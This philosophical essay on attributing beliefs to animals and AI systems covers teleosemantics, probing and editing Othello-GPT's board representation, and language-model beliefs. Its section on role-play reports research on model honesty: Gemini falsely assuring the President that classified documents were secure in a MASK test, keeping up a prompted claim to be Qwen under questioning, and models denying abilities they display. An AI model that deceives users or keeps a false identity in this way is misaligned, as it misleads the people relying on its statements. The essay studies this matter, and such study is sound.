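A frog flicks its tongue at passing flies, and also at a small lead pellet moved across its field of view. If the frog's inner state represents whatever causes that state, then it represents "fly or moving pellet", and the frog can never make a mistake. Yet we would like to say that the frog mistakes the pellet for a fly.

Philosophers who accept teleosemantics, such as Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, explain the frog's mistake by what its state is for. Hearts are for pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Similarly, the frog's state is for getting the tongue to something nourishing. In Millikan's version, the state represents the condition that must hold for the behaviour it causes to do its job in the normal way. When the target is a pellet, that condition doesn't hold, so the state is false. Teleosemantics resembles success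 semantics, but it appeals to past success instead of the animal's present desires, so it doesn't have to begin with an account of desire.

Philosophers who agree that the function of the frog's state determines what it represents still disagree about what that is. For Millikan, it represents frog food, because the tongue-flicks that helped past frogs survive were the ones that brought in food. Karen Neander argued that it represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system has the function of detecting. It is also natural to say that the frog sees a fly. Nearly everything in the frog's pond that fits one of these descriptions fits all three, but an inedible pellet moving past the frog fits only Neander's. If Neander is right, a frog that snaps at the pellet has not misperceived it.

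Fodor thought that facts about evolution couldn't determine which of these descriptions is correct. If all the flies in the pond are small dark moving things, then frogs that survived by eating flies also survived by eating small dark moving things. The usual reply is that when two properties always occur together, only one of them may have helped the animal survive. Hearts make a noise whenever they pump, but only the pumping kept animals alive. In the same way, the frogs benefited because flies were nourishing, not because they were dark. Neander can answer, though, that the darkness helped too, because the frogs used it to find their food. So the theory rules out exchanges that depend on pure coincidence, but it's unclear whether it allows us to exchange "food" and "small dark moving thing".

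We may not need a that-clause to report the frog's state. The state leads to only one kind of response, so it does badly on Starzak and Newen's test for belief. They use Millikan's term "pushmi-pullyu representation" for a state that both describes the world and directs behaviour. "Snap there!" would report the frog's state about as well as "there is food there".

Fido is a better candidate for belief, and teleosemantics offers a new way to think about the plastic bone covered in soya. If the function of his state is to lead him to nourishment, he is wrong about the bone. If he acquired the state because digging in such places had brought him something tasty to chew, he may be right, because the soya is tasty. We may not know enough about dogs to decide, but we know that his history and that of his ancestors would settle the question.

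The best-known objection to teleosemantics also concerns its appeal to history. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by pure chance, turning a dead tree into an exact duplicate of him. If the lightning produced a duplicate of Fido instead, the duplicate would trot to the spot by the fence, dig up the bone and guard it from other dogs. Nothing in him would have a history of being useful, so according to teleosemantics he would believe nothing, at least at first. Many defenders accept this, but anyone persuaded by Stich's comparison of the man and the dog will find it hard to accept, because the duplicate's states would have all the causes and effects that made it plausible that Fido has beliefs.

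### Sentences as numbers on a scale

According to the measurement view, which Paul Churchland and later Robert Matthews developed, we use sentences to describe beliefs much as we use numbers to describe temperatures. We can describe a cup of tea as 60 °C, though it doesn't contain the number 60, because relations between numbers match relations between temperatures. Similarly, "The dog believes that the squirrel is in the tree" places the dog's state on a scale of sentences. If two sentences contradict each other, the states they mark tend to displace each other. If one sentence implies another, the state marked by the first tends to lead to the state marked by the second.

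If this is right, Stich's argument fails at its first step, because using "tree" in a that-clause does not attribute our concept of a tree to the dog, just as using "60" to report the temperature of tea does not attribute knowledge of arithmetic to the tea. The words in the clause would not need to correspond to separate parts of the dog's state.

Quine's mouse makes more sense on this view. Quine suggested that a mouse that fears a cat "fears-true" an English sentence, and the objection was that mice have no attitudes to English sentences. But he compared this way of talking to "describing a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise". The current went round in that direction even though there were no clocks. Similarly, we could use an English sentence to describe the mouse's fear without supposing that the mouse has any relation to English. However, we know what makes the current clockwise,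 whereas Quine doesn't tell us what makes one sentence rather than another the right one for the mouse.

We can exchange two terms in a belief report when the resulting sentences describe the same state. We need separate sentences about Superman and Clark Kent to report Lois's beliefs because she has two states that lead her to do different things. If nothing in the dog corresponds to the difference between "that oak" and "the oldest tree in sight", the two reports could describe one state, just as 20 °C and 68 °F, in Davidson's comparison, describe one temperature.

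A scale can have more structure than the things we measure with it. Geologists rate minerals for hardness from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which others. Corundum scores 9 and diamond 10, but diamond is several times harder than corundum. We know to ignore the size of the gaps between scores because the scale records only the order. When we use English sentences as the scale for a dog's beliefs, the sentences have countless logical consequences, many of which correspond to nothing in the dog. For example, "the squirrel is in the tree" implies that a rodent is in a plant. We have no general rule for which consequences to ignore, although an experimenter who introduces a word such as "sweetwet" and explains which inferences a rat will make supplies part of one.

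The measurement view also has to be combined with another theory, because it explains how sentences can describe a dog's states but not which facts about those states the sentences have to match. These might be facts about which possibilities the dog leaves open, for example, or about when his actions succeed.

### When no sentence fits exactly

The theories so far allow that some sentence could give the content of a dog's belief correctly. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Daniel Dennett doubted that we should expect to have one. Suppose a dog is looking at a piece of steak. We could say that he recognises it as food, as meat or as beef, but presumably none of these words matches the way he groups things. Dennett thought that English has no word for what the dog recognises it as, and that this is unsurprising because there is no reason for a dog's brain to draw the same distinctions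 as a dictionary. Replacing "beef" with "meat" may make the report slightly better, but it won't make it exact. It seems we could solve this problem by stipulating new words.

Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, argues that new words would not be enough for us to know what animals are thinking. He describes Sarah, a chimpanzee who took part in research for most of her life. In one study, she watched someone trying to reach bananas that were too far away, and she picked a stick instead of a key. She picked the key when someone was trapped in a cage. The researchers concluded that she had the concepts of intention, belief and knowledge, but others doubted that our concepts captured how she saw the scene. Sarah had also learned a simple language, but this didn't settle the argument because people then had to work out what her words meant.

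Beck thinks we can translate a foreign sentence largely because we can translate its words. If speakers accept "Schnee ist weiss" and "Milch ist weiss" but reject "Schnee ist rot", we can use the repeated words to work out what each sentence means. Animal thoughts also have parts, in his view, but the parts don't combine the way words do, so we can't match them with our words. He compares the thoughts to the Mona Lisa. "A woman smirks slyly" is true of the painting, but there are many ways to smirk slyly. A list of the colour at every point would be more precise, but it would describe how to copy the painting rather than what it shows. Beck's claim is only that animal thoughts are not like sentences, not that animals think in pictures.

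This claim can be about how a belief's content is structured, which Beck (2023) distinguishes from claims about the representation's physical vehicle in the brain. Claims about the structure of content depend on broad patterns in what the thinker can do. Many animals can compare quantities, for example, but how well they do it depends on the ratio between them. They find it easier to tell 10 things from 20 than 20 from 30, although the difference is ten both times. If a rat has learned to press a lever about eight times, "the rat believes that it has to press eight times" is too precise. "About eight times" is closer, but it leaves out how the rat's accuracy falls off on either side of eight. Beck places such states between perception and the kind of thought that sentences express.

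Whether animals' representations can be translated exactly into sentences depends on what content is. If Stalnaker is right that content is a set of possible situations, a sentence and a state with a completely different structure could have the same content, just as a column of mercury and a row of digits can show the same temperature. Beck's view requires content to have its own structure. He may be right, since the rat's way of representing eight explains the pattern of its mistakes, and a set of possibilities alone doesn't account for that pattern. But then the same difficulty arises with people. Starzak and Newen quote an earlier paper in which Beck says that we can't find the right words for some of our own basic representations either, and that "indeterminacy begins at home". When people can't state exactly how far away a ball is, we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs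 about the distance.

Stich thought that accepting beliefs without statable content meant giving up truth and, with it, rationality. In 1979, he saw "no obvious account of truth for such beliefs". Success semantics and Stalnaker's possibilities are both attempts to provide one. If Fido's belief is true in just those conditions where acting on it gets him what he wants, it can be true or false even if nobody can put it into words. We can also call his reasoning good if it tends to take him from beliefs that lead to successful action to others that do too. Whether we can accept such beliefs without giving up truth and rationality therefore depends on whether one of these theories succeeds, and both have problems.

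Stich also predicted that if psychologists revised the concept of belief to suit their own purposes, content would be one of the first things they removed. They would keep the idea of a state with certain causes and effects, and stop asking what was believed. The revised concept would suit an animal whose states play the right role even when we can't say what it believes, but not the psychologists who study what rats expect from a lever, because they explain the rats' behaviour by what the rats expect.

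### Belief in degrees and belief in different styles

Starzak and Newen suggest that we have been asking too much of belief reports, about people as well as animals. They discuss Davy, who comes home crying after his first day at school. His mother might say that he thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict, or that he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Either report explains why he is crying, even if he doesn't know the teacher's name or where she comes from. In everyday life, we choose words that suit the listener and the purpose, and we accept a report that is close enough to explain what the person does.

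How closely we can describe the content of an animal's state depends on how belief-like the state is, which is a matter of degree. Vervet monkeys flee differently from eagles, snakes and leopards, and what they register about each predator is closely tied to one kind of escape. But they use what they know about social relations for many purposes. A monkey's states about its companions may therefore be more belief-like than its states about leopards. Starzak and Newen also look for some structure in the information, such as an ability to represent one object as having several properties. Alex, a grey parrot, could classify the same object as red, round and wooden, and could recognise each property in other objects.

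Their most detailed example is a rat in an eight-armed maze. Rats can learn that if they find ordinary food in the second arm in the morning, they will find chocolate in the seventh arm at midday. Starzak and Newen think this amounts to a belief, because the rats combine information about the kind of food, the place and the time, and can learn new combinations. A five-year-old who learned the same rule would connect it with far more other knowledge. So we should understand such reports relative to the believer, as we do when we say that a three-year-old believes that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow. That report explains why she is painting him a picture without implying that she can define "uncle".

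This gives a sensible answer to Stich's worry that Fido knows too little about bones, but it leaves us unable to say exactly where belief begins. Starzak and Newen accept this drawback and point out that Davidson can't say exactly how many background beliefs a believer needs, either. A more pressing problem is that a report can be relative to the rat only if we know something about rats. Otherwise, "the rat believes that there is chocolate in the seventh arm" could mislead a listener about as much as it informs them.

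Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, argues that the word "belief" covers two kinds of thing. Attitudes of belief are what ordinary people attribute to one another and to their pets. To have one is to be disposed to act, react, think and feel in ways that fit the attributor's everyday model of what it is to take the world to be a certain way. Cognitive states of belief are inner parts of a mind that some scientists think produce behaviour. For example, Curry's cats are meowing at 7:28 in the evening because they wrongly believe it is dinner time, which is at nine. Curry is confident about this attitude but doesn't claim to know what inner state causes the meowing, or whether it works like anything in a person. He recommends staying agnostic about whether animals have cognitive states of belief until there is better evidence.

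People also have different models for different species. A person who believes that it is dinner time may say so, while a cat with the same belief whines and rubs against someone's legs. Curry says the two can share a belief but believe it in different styles. So when we use a that-clause to describe a cat's belief, we specify which model fits the cat, and how freely we can substitute terms in the clause depends on that model. If dinner time is also the hour the vet recommended, most people would expect the same behavior from a cat whichever way we describe its belief, but they might expect different behavior from its owner.

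The distinction between the attitude and the inner state helps with Stich's verdict that animals have beliefs "a little bit". Stich thought that our concept of belief doesn't settle whether a state is a belief when it has the role of one but no content we can state. Curry can say that there are two questions here and that each may have a definite answer. On this view the cats have the attitude, and scientists still have to find out about the inner state. But if having an attitude consists in fitting an attributor's model, two people with different models of cats could disagree about what a cat believes while agreeing about everything it does or would do. The two researchers who agreed about every test of Fido's "chewbone" would then have nothing left to be wrong about, unless they meant to describe his inner state.

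The table compares the accounts.

| Account | What fixes the content | What a that-clause does for an animal | When terms are interchangeable | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of possibilities | The situations in which the belief is true | Picks out those situations | When the sentences are true in all the same situations | Merges necessarily equivalent contents |
| States of affairs | What the believer acts as if were so | Identifies a state of affairs | When they name the same thing or property | Leaves out ways of thinking |
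| Success semantics | The condition under which action satisfies desire | States that condition | When success depends on the same condition | Unforeseen obstacles, and the content of desires |
| Teleosemantics | The condition the state needs to do its job | States that condition | Not by mere coincidence; versions differ beyond that | Fly, food or dark thing; creatures with no history |
| Measurement view | Facts that another theory has to supply | Gives the state a place on our scale | When both sentences mark the same state | Which consequences to ignore |
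| No exact sentence | The animal's own classifications or structure | Approximates at best | When the approximation is as good | Explaining truth without a sentence |
| Degrees of belief-likeness | Structured information with many uses | Approximates, relative to the kind of animal | When the report still explains the behaviour | No sharp line, and reports that can mislead |
| Attitudes of belief | Dispositions that fit an everyday model | Says which model fits | When the model treats them alike | Attributors may have different models |

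## Artificial systems that do not use language

Stich remarked that automata, too, might have states that play the role of beliefs although nobody can state their content. People could mostly only guess what went on inside Fido, but researchers can record an artificial network's internal states, alter one of them and see what the network does next. We can therefore test the that-clause in a belief report against this internal evidence as well as the network's ordinary behaviour.

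### Thermostats and chess computers

In a simple thermostat, a metal coil tightens or slackens with the temperature and switches the heating. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued that we can properly say a thermostat has beliefs. In a paper of 1995 on animals and machines, Allen doesn't try to settle that dispute. He offers three tests for whether an internal state is about something:

- **The state controls what the system does.** The thermostat's plastic housing also expands in the warmth, but only the coil switches the heating, so only the coil passes.
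- **Similar states helped earlier systems to survive.** This is Millikan's idea, and Allen points out that acacia trees pass. When antelope eat their leaves, they release ethylene, and trees downwind respond by making their own leaves more poisonous.
- **The system can tell when the state is misleading.** The thermostat fails, because if somebody pulls on the coil, it responds just as it would to a change in temperature.

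For comparison, Allen describes male vervet monkeys that were gentler with an infant when they could see its mother watching. After a few experiences with a one-way mirror that hid her, they spent more time inspecting the mirror than dealing with the infant. He admits this is only an anecdote.

We can say that a thermostat represents the room as cold, however we describe the room. But its behaviour gives us no reason to choose "the room is cold" over "the coil is in its cold position" as what it represents, so Davidson's doubt about choosing between that-clauses seems right in this case.

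Davidson asked for much more than Allen's tests do. In two essays of 1990, both in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't think. If a friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still consider the friend a person and would change his mind about what people can be made of. But he thought that a chess computer plays chess only in a metaphorical sense. To really play, it would have to want to win, which requires knowing what winning is in other activities and having other desires that compete with this one. A computer can also tell us that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but it doesn't know this unless it knows what a flight is and that Tuesday is a day of the week. Davidson says that until a machine has much of the basic information that people have, information can be represented in it without the machine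 having that information.

We can postpone the question of whether these systems have beliefs by reporting what they represent instead. Like "believes," "represents" takes that-clauses, and reports that use it can be either opaque or transparent.

### Finding a board in a list of moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Black and White take turns placing a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The disc on a square can therefore change colour several times after it is placed.

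In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the training included no information that the symbols stood for squares, or about which squares were next to each other. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Li and colleagues showed that it hadn't simply memorised games by training another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

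The researchers used probes to find out whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. At each stage of processing, Othello-GPT's activity is a list of 512 numbers, x. A linear probe multiplies x by a table of weights, W, to get a score for each possible answer (here "black", "white" and "empty") and picks the highest. A non-linear probe can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

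The linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares, which was not much better than probes of an untrained network. The best non-linear probe was wrong about only 1.7%, compared with about a quarter for non-linear probes of an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple form.

### "Black" or "mine"?

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation of the board by changing how they labelled the discs. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% with "black" and "white".

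Suppose a black disc stays on square E6 for ten moves. The label "black" is correct throughout, but the correct label alternates between "mine" and "yours" with each turn, and so does the network's state for that square. A linear probe that relies on one pattern for "black" fails because the pattern that goes with black on one turn goes with white on the next.

Whether the network represents that E6 is black depends on how we read "black". On Black's turn, "Black" and "the player about to move" pick out the same player, much as "Superman" and "Clark Kent" pick out the same man. "Of this square, the network represents it as occupied by black" is acceptable if we treat "black" as a name for the player and move it outside the clause along with the square. The report then becomes "Of E6 and Black, the network represents the first as occupied by the second". This is true on either player's turn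 and leaves open how the network picks out Black.

If "occupied by black" stays inside the clause, the phrase has to match the network's own classification, and it doesn't. Someone who relied on "the network represents that E6 is black" would expect the network's state for E6 to stay the same until the disc changed colour, but that state changes after every move.

"Mine" is also not quite right, because it suggests a point of view that we have no reason to attribute to Othello-GPT, which predicts the moves of both players and is neither of them. "E6 belongs to the player about to move" fits the evidence just as well and is a weaker claim.

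A non-linear probe can recover the colour of the disc on E6, but this doesn't show that the network represents E6 as black. The colour follows from whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player, so the probe may be computing it from those two facts. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, but they also doubt that linear probes always reveal its natural categories. Suppose a network computing gravity had a unit whose activity was the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. To choose between such descriptions, we need to know how the rest of the network uses the unit's activity.

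### Editing the board

A probe may find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, and then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They counted an error for each legal move missing from the predictions and each illegal move included. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if they had stayed the same. In a second set of tests, no legal game could have led to the altered board, so it can't have appeared in the network's training data. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for unchanged predictions.

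Nanda and colleagues made the change with a single addition:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is the direction their linear probe uses for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the push. They applied the push at each layer, or stage of processing. Changing the owner of a disc in this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

These results are good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. They don't by themselves favour "mine" over "black", because Li and colleagues did almost as well with a probe for colours. Better evidence for "mine" is that the same direction works for both players. If Nanda and colleagues are right, pushing the state for E6 towards "mine" makes the network predict moves as if the disc were black on Black's turn and white on White's. Reading the direction as "black" would therefore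 be wrong whenever it is White's turn. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that take in only the earlier moves of the player about to move, and other parts that take in only the opponent's.

The experiments with rats and levers distinguished between rival descriptions in a similar way, but with a network, researchers can create the case that distinguishes them by changing the network's internal state directly.

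### What later work has changed

Later work has supported the main finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard extended the tests from small networks to seven families of models and reported further support. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of networks trained on poker, describes similar work on chess, where editing the features for pieces and squares shifts the predicted moves in the expected way.

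Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well a classifier could label the board's squares without information from inside the network. Given only which player placed each disc and when, with no calculation of which discs changed colour, the classifier labelled 80% of squares correctly. The linear probe for black and white reached only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of captures. For the relative labels "mine" and "yours", the classifier reached 81% and the probe 99%. The preprint doesn't test whether the network uses the information the probe finds, but it strengthens the case for the relative labels.

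However, the original results also show that from about the middle of the game, the network often finds the right moves at an earlier layer than the one at which the probe can read the whole board correctly. Perhaps it has a short cut for crowded boards, on which most empty squares are legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that editing the board still works late in the game, so the network still uses it then, but we can't assume that every prediction depends on it.

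Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. A direction that a probe found for one game altered the network's representation of the board in the other game nearly as well as that game's own direction did. The networks seem to represent the board in the same way under both sets of rules.

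In another pair, the rules were the same but a scrambled code assigned the symbols to different squares. The directions for the same square in the two codes were no more alike than random ones, with a similarity of about 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After Chawla and colleagues rotated one whole set of directions to fit the other, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. So the network represents a given position in two ways, much as Pierre had two names for one city. The transparent report "Of this corner square, the network represents it as occupied" is true in both codes. But it leaves out the code, which a researcher would need to know to edit the square.

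Even a transparent report can be wrong, because it assumes that the network has some state about the thing we name. A network trained on Othello does seem to have a state for each square. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) finds that a network trained on Sudoku organizes its representation by the groups of cells that the rules tie together, rather than by individual cell. If so, the report "of this cell, the network represents it as containing a 7" may name a cell that no single state of the network is about, even if we could work out the 7 from the network's states for the groups.

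### A concept that chess players lacked

In Othello, the right words already existed, and Nanda and colleagues only had to try them. A harder case is a system whose classifications match no existing word. The chess program AlphaZero is a good place to look for one, because it learned by playing against itself and not from human games. Li and colleagues point out that its designers built in the rules and the basic structure of the board, so it didn't have to discover what a square is. But nobody taught it which positions are promising.

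Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's internal activity for directions that distinguish the lines of play it chose from inferior ones. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of the program could learn the corresponding concept from example positions and apply it to new ones, and if the direction was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. They then tested four grandmasters on chess positions, showed them AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, and tested them again on new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the second test.

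This is encouraging for the proposal to make up words such as "chewbone", because we could name one of these directions and explain the name with examples, without first having a definition. It also helps with Stich's complaint that a list of the features Fido responds to doesn't give us his concept, because a grandmaster who can pick out new cases has something more useful than a list of numbers from inside AlphaZero.

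The experiment doesn't establish that the grandmasters acquired AlphaZero's concept. Only four took part, and practice may explain part of their improvement. They might also have found a different idea that leads to the same moves in most of the test positions. Researchers could look for positions in which the two ideas lead to different moves, and they could edit the direction to see whether AlphaZero's choice changes in the way the new word would lead them to expect. Bennett could use only the first method with animals.

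### What would make it a belief?

Othello-GPT's board passes Allen's first test, since editing it changes the predicted moves. It arguably passes the second, if training can stand in for survival, because training strengthened whatever led to good predictions. One result is relevant to the third test. When Li and colleagues changed a disc at one layer, the next layer sometimes changed it back, and they had to repeat the edit at several layers before it lasted.

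Later layers still receive information from earlier activity that the edit didn't change, and this information outweighs a single edit. That explains the result more simply than supposing that the network noticed a mistake. After enough edits, the network predicts moves for the false board. It has no way to check which board is correct, whereas the vervets could inspect the mirror.

Othello-GPT's representation of the board does worse on Starzak and Newen's test of serving several ends, because the model uses it only to predict the next move. Li and colleagues trained another copy on championship games, and its predictions were also affected by squares irrelevant to whether a move was legal, but this copy too had only one task. The networks that play by two sets of rules do slightly better, since they use one representation of the board to make different choices under each set.

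A better test would be to train a network to play any legal move, the move that captures the most discs, or the move that captures the fewest, depending on a signal at the start of each game. We could then edit the network's representation of E6 and see whether that single edit changed all three choices to fit the new board. If it did, and if the network could also use the board in a task it learned later, its state would combine with different goals much as a belief combines with different desires. Saying that the network believes something about the board would then explain more than saying that it represents the board. On present evidence, it is enough to say that Othello-GPT represents the board.

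Davidson would still object that the network has the wrong history. He thought a computer that had never had contact with dogs couldn't mean *dog* by "dog", even if it used the word correctly. Othello-GPT has had no contact with discs or boards, and neither has the program that generated the random games it was trained on.

Unlike a dog, a position in Othello doesn't have to be a physical thing. Two people can play without a board by calling out moves, and it can still be true that E6 belongs to Black. Lists of moves are therefore enough for contact with the game, though not with colours. In a report about this network, "black" can only mean the player who moved first.

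## Language models and the that-clause

Othello-GPT outputs moves, so researchers had to supply all the words in reports of what it represents. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce words themselves. They learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, and their developers then train them to answer questions and follow instructions. By Kripke's disquotational principle, a normal speaker who sincerely assents to "p" after reflection believes that p. So perhaps we can find out what a model believes by asking it.

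The principle's conditions are hard to apply to language models. Models use English words in the standard way well enough for most purposes, so we can grant that they are normal speakers, but it is much less clear when they are sincere. We usually presume that people are sincere unless something suggests otherwise, but developers train models to write whatever a user asks for, including speeches for liars and villains. Training can also give a model a stock answer to a question. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that models sometimes deny having abilities that they plainly display elsewhere. The condition "after reflection" is also hard to apply, because a model may answer differently if it first writes out some reasoning.

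### Role-play and changes of belief

MASK, a test of honesty in language models, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were and described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in this situation. They asked four Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and three rated most kinds of MASK prompt as far less plausible than prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues admit that the question itself may have raised the models' suspicion.

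A different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini kept saying so under questioning, and stopped only when given convincing evidence or prompts designed to break its instructions. When the prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen", the effect disappeared. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If Gemini had only been obeying orders, it should have obeyed the order to pretend just as firmly. I don't think this quite settles it, since an instruction to pretend also implies stopping at some point. But if they are right, Gemini was sincere when it said that it was Qwen, although it would have denied this before the prompt.

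Assent looks the same in both cases, so we need other evidence. With animals, we can usually guess what they want and work out from their actions what they believe. With a model, we are unsure of both its desires and its beliefs. And when a chatbot only writes, we have no other behavior to compare with what it writes.

### Predicting decisions from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers cohere as they would if it had beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average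 result.

For each case, the model gave 16 responses. Three were estimates of how likely something was, such as a number between 0 and 1. The other 13 were decisions, and 12 of these came in matched sets. For example, one prompt might tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. In a third, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Anyone who maximises the expected payoff should start saying yes to all three at the same probability, because a payoff of r to 1 is worth taking when the probability is at least 1/(r + 1).

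Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For each decision j, they used the formula

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ greater than 0,

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z). The formula allows each decision its own threshold and its own amount of noise, but a higher z must always make "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction, the exercise would prove nothing, because a flexible enough formula can squeeze any behaviour into one number.

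Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put roughly 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variation in the responses. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Some of these models were less likely to say yes to a bet than to the equivalent rule about probabilities, a difference that had largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, the formula also worked when Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two areas and two styles of decision and applied it to the third of each.

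These results partly meet Starzak and Newen's test, since the model uses the same piece of information under different payoffs. They also partly vindicate disquotation. In the best models, the probability a model gave when asked had more than 90% of the predictive power of all its other responses combined. But nothing in the prompts gave the models a reason to mislead anyone. The decisions were also multiple-choice answers, so the experiment compares verbal responses with other verbal responses. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

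The experiment also doesn't settle which that-clause to use. When the question is whether Jamie is a werewolf, all 16 prompts call the player "Jamie". We learn how strongly the model takes Jamie to be a werewolf, but not whether it would give the same answer about "the player who spoke last". Testing this would require changing how the prompts refer to the player while keeping the decision the same.

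### Which thing has the belief?

Thousands of copies of one model can run at once, each working on different text. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, a particular set of trained weights, from an instance, the model together with the text it is working on. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, and collected five probability estimates after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. One instance may therefore believe that Jamie is a werewolf while another instance of the same model doesn't.

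Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, although the belief is inactive. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that a network's weights would hold standing beliefs like this one, while its activity at a given moment would hold its current judgments. So we can sensibly say that a model believes that Paris is the capital of France, but we should usually attribute an opinion about Jamie to an instance.

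### Critics, defenders and criteria

Chalmers wants researchers to build systems that keep a running log of an AI system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes. The log would need to record whole propositions and not just active concepts, since the concepts *kill* and *humans* could be part of "kill humans" or of "don't kill humans". It would also need to record the system's attitude to each proposition, because believing that a war has begun is different from wanting one.

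The writer of the log has to choose its words. Chalmers mentions two views of propositions. If propositions consist of concepts, Lois's log needs separate entries for Superman and Clark Kent. If they are sets of possible worlds, as in Stalnaker's theory, one entry covers both. Chalmers also quotes Lewis, who wanted to know what a man called Karl believes, both in Karl's words and in ours. With a dog, we can only hope for a version in our words. A language model also produces a version in its own words, which may not match ours.

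Many critics think none of this is literally true of language models. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two of the critics' strategies. One is to point to the models' failures. A student who does well in one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance in everyone else's has probably memorised the answers, and a model whose ability vanishes when a question changes slightly may have done the same. The other is to explain a model's behaviour by how it came about, so that beliefs aren't needed to explain it.

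Grzankowski and colleagues find neither strategy decisive. A failure counts against an ability only if lacking the ability is the best explanation for the failure. Models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", for instance, because they receive text in chunks and have no direct access to single letters. People make systematic mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer without noticing that it was Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues defend the modest view that our habit of attributing beliefs and desires to models gives us some reason to think they have them, though further evidence could overturn it. They recommend far more caution about attributing consciousness to models.

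The reply about failures needs support in each case. We excuse the Moses mistake because the same people can tell us that Noah built the Ark. If nothing else suggested that a model had the right information, we would have no grounds for calling its mistake a slip. Criteria for the model's internal states could help. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Roughly, an internal state is belief-like if it tends to track the truth (accuracy), fits with the model's related states (coherence), works in the same way across different subjects (uniformity), and affects what the model does (use). A probe can find a state that meets the accuracy criterion but not the use criterion.

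### The same fact under another name

Davidson could not find out whether a dog thinks of the oak as the oldest tree in sight. We can ask a language model the same question about "the oak" and "the oldest tree in sight" and compare its answers. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) explicitly connected this kind of comparison with Frege by treating paraphrases and translations as possible changes of sense.

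Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, collected 14,672 facts and 15,888 alternative names for the people and things in them, then asked 13 models the same questions using different names. When asked for David Guetta's occupation, Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly answered that he is a DJ. When asked about Jack Back, a name Guetta also records under, it answered "actor". Sometimes the less official name worked better. Pythia gave the wrong sport for the footballer José García Castro but the right one for "Pepillo II", his nickname.

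The models handled changes of spelling and punctuation well, common mistakes less well, and aliases and abbreviations worst. Larger models were often more consistent, but even the two strongest tested, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 3 30B, sometimes recalled a fact under one name but not another. Both are well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

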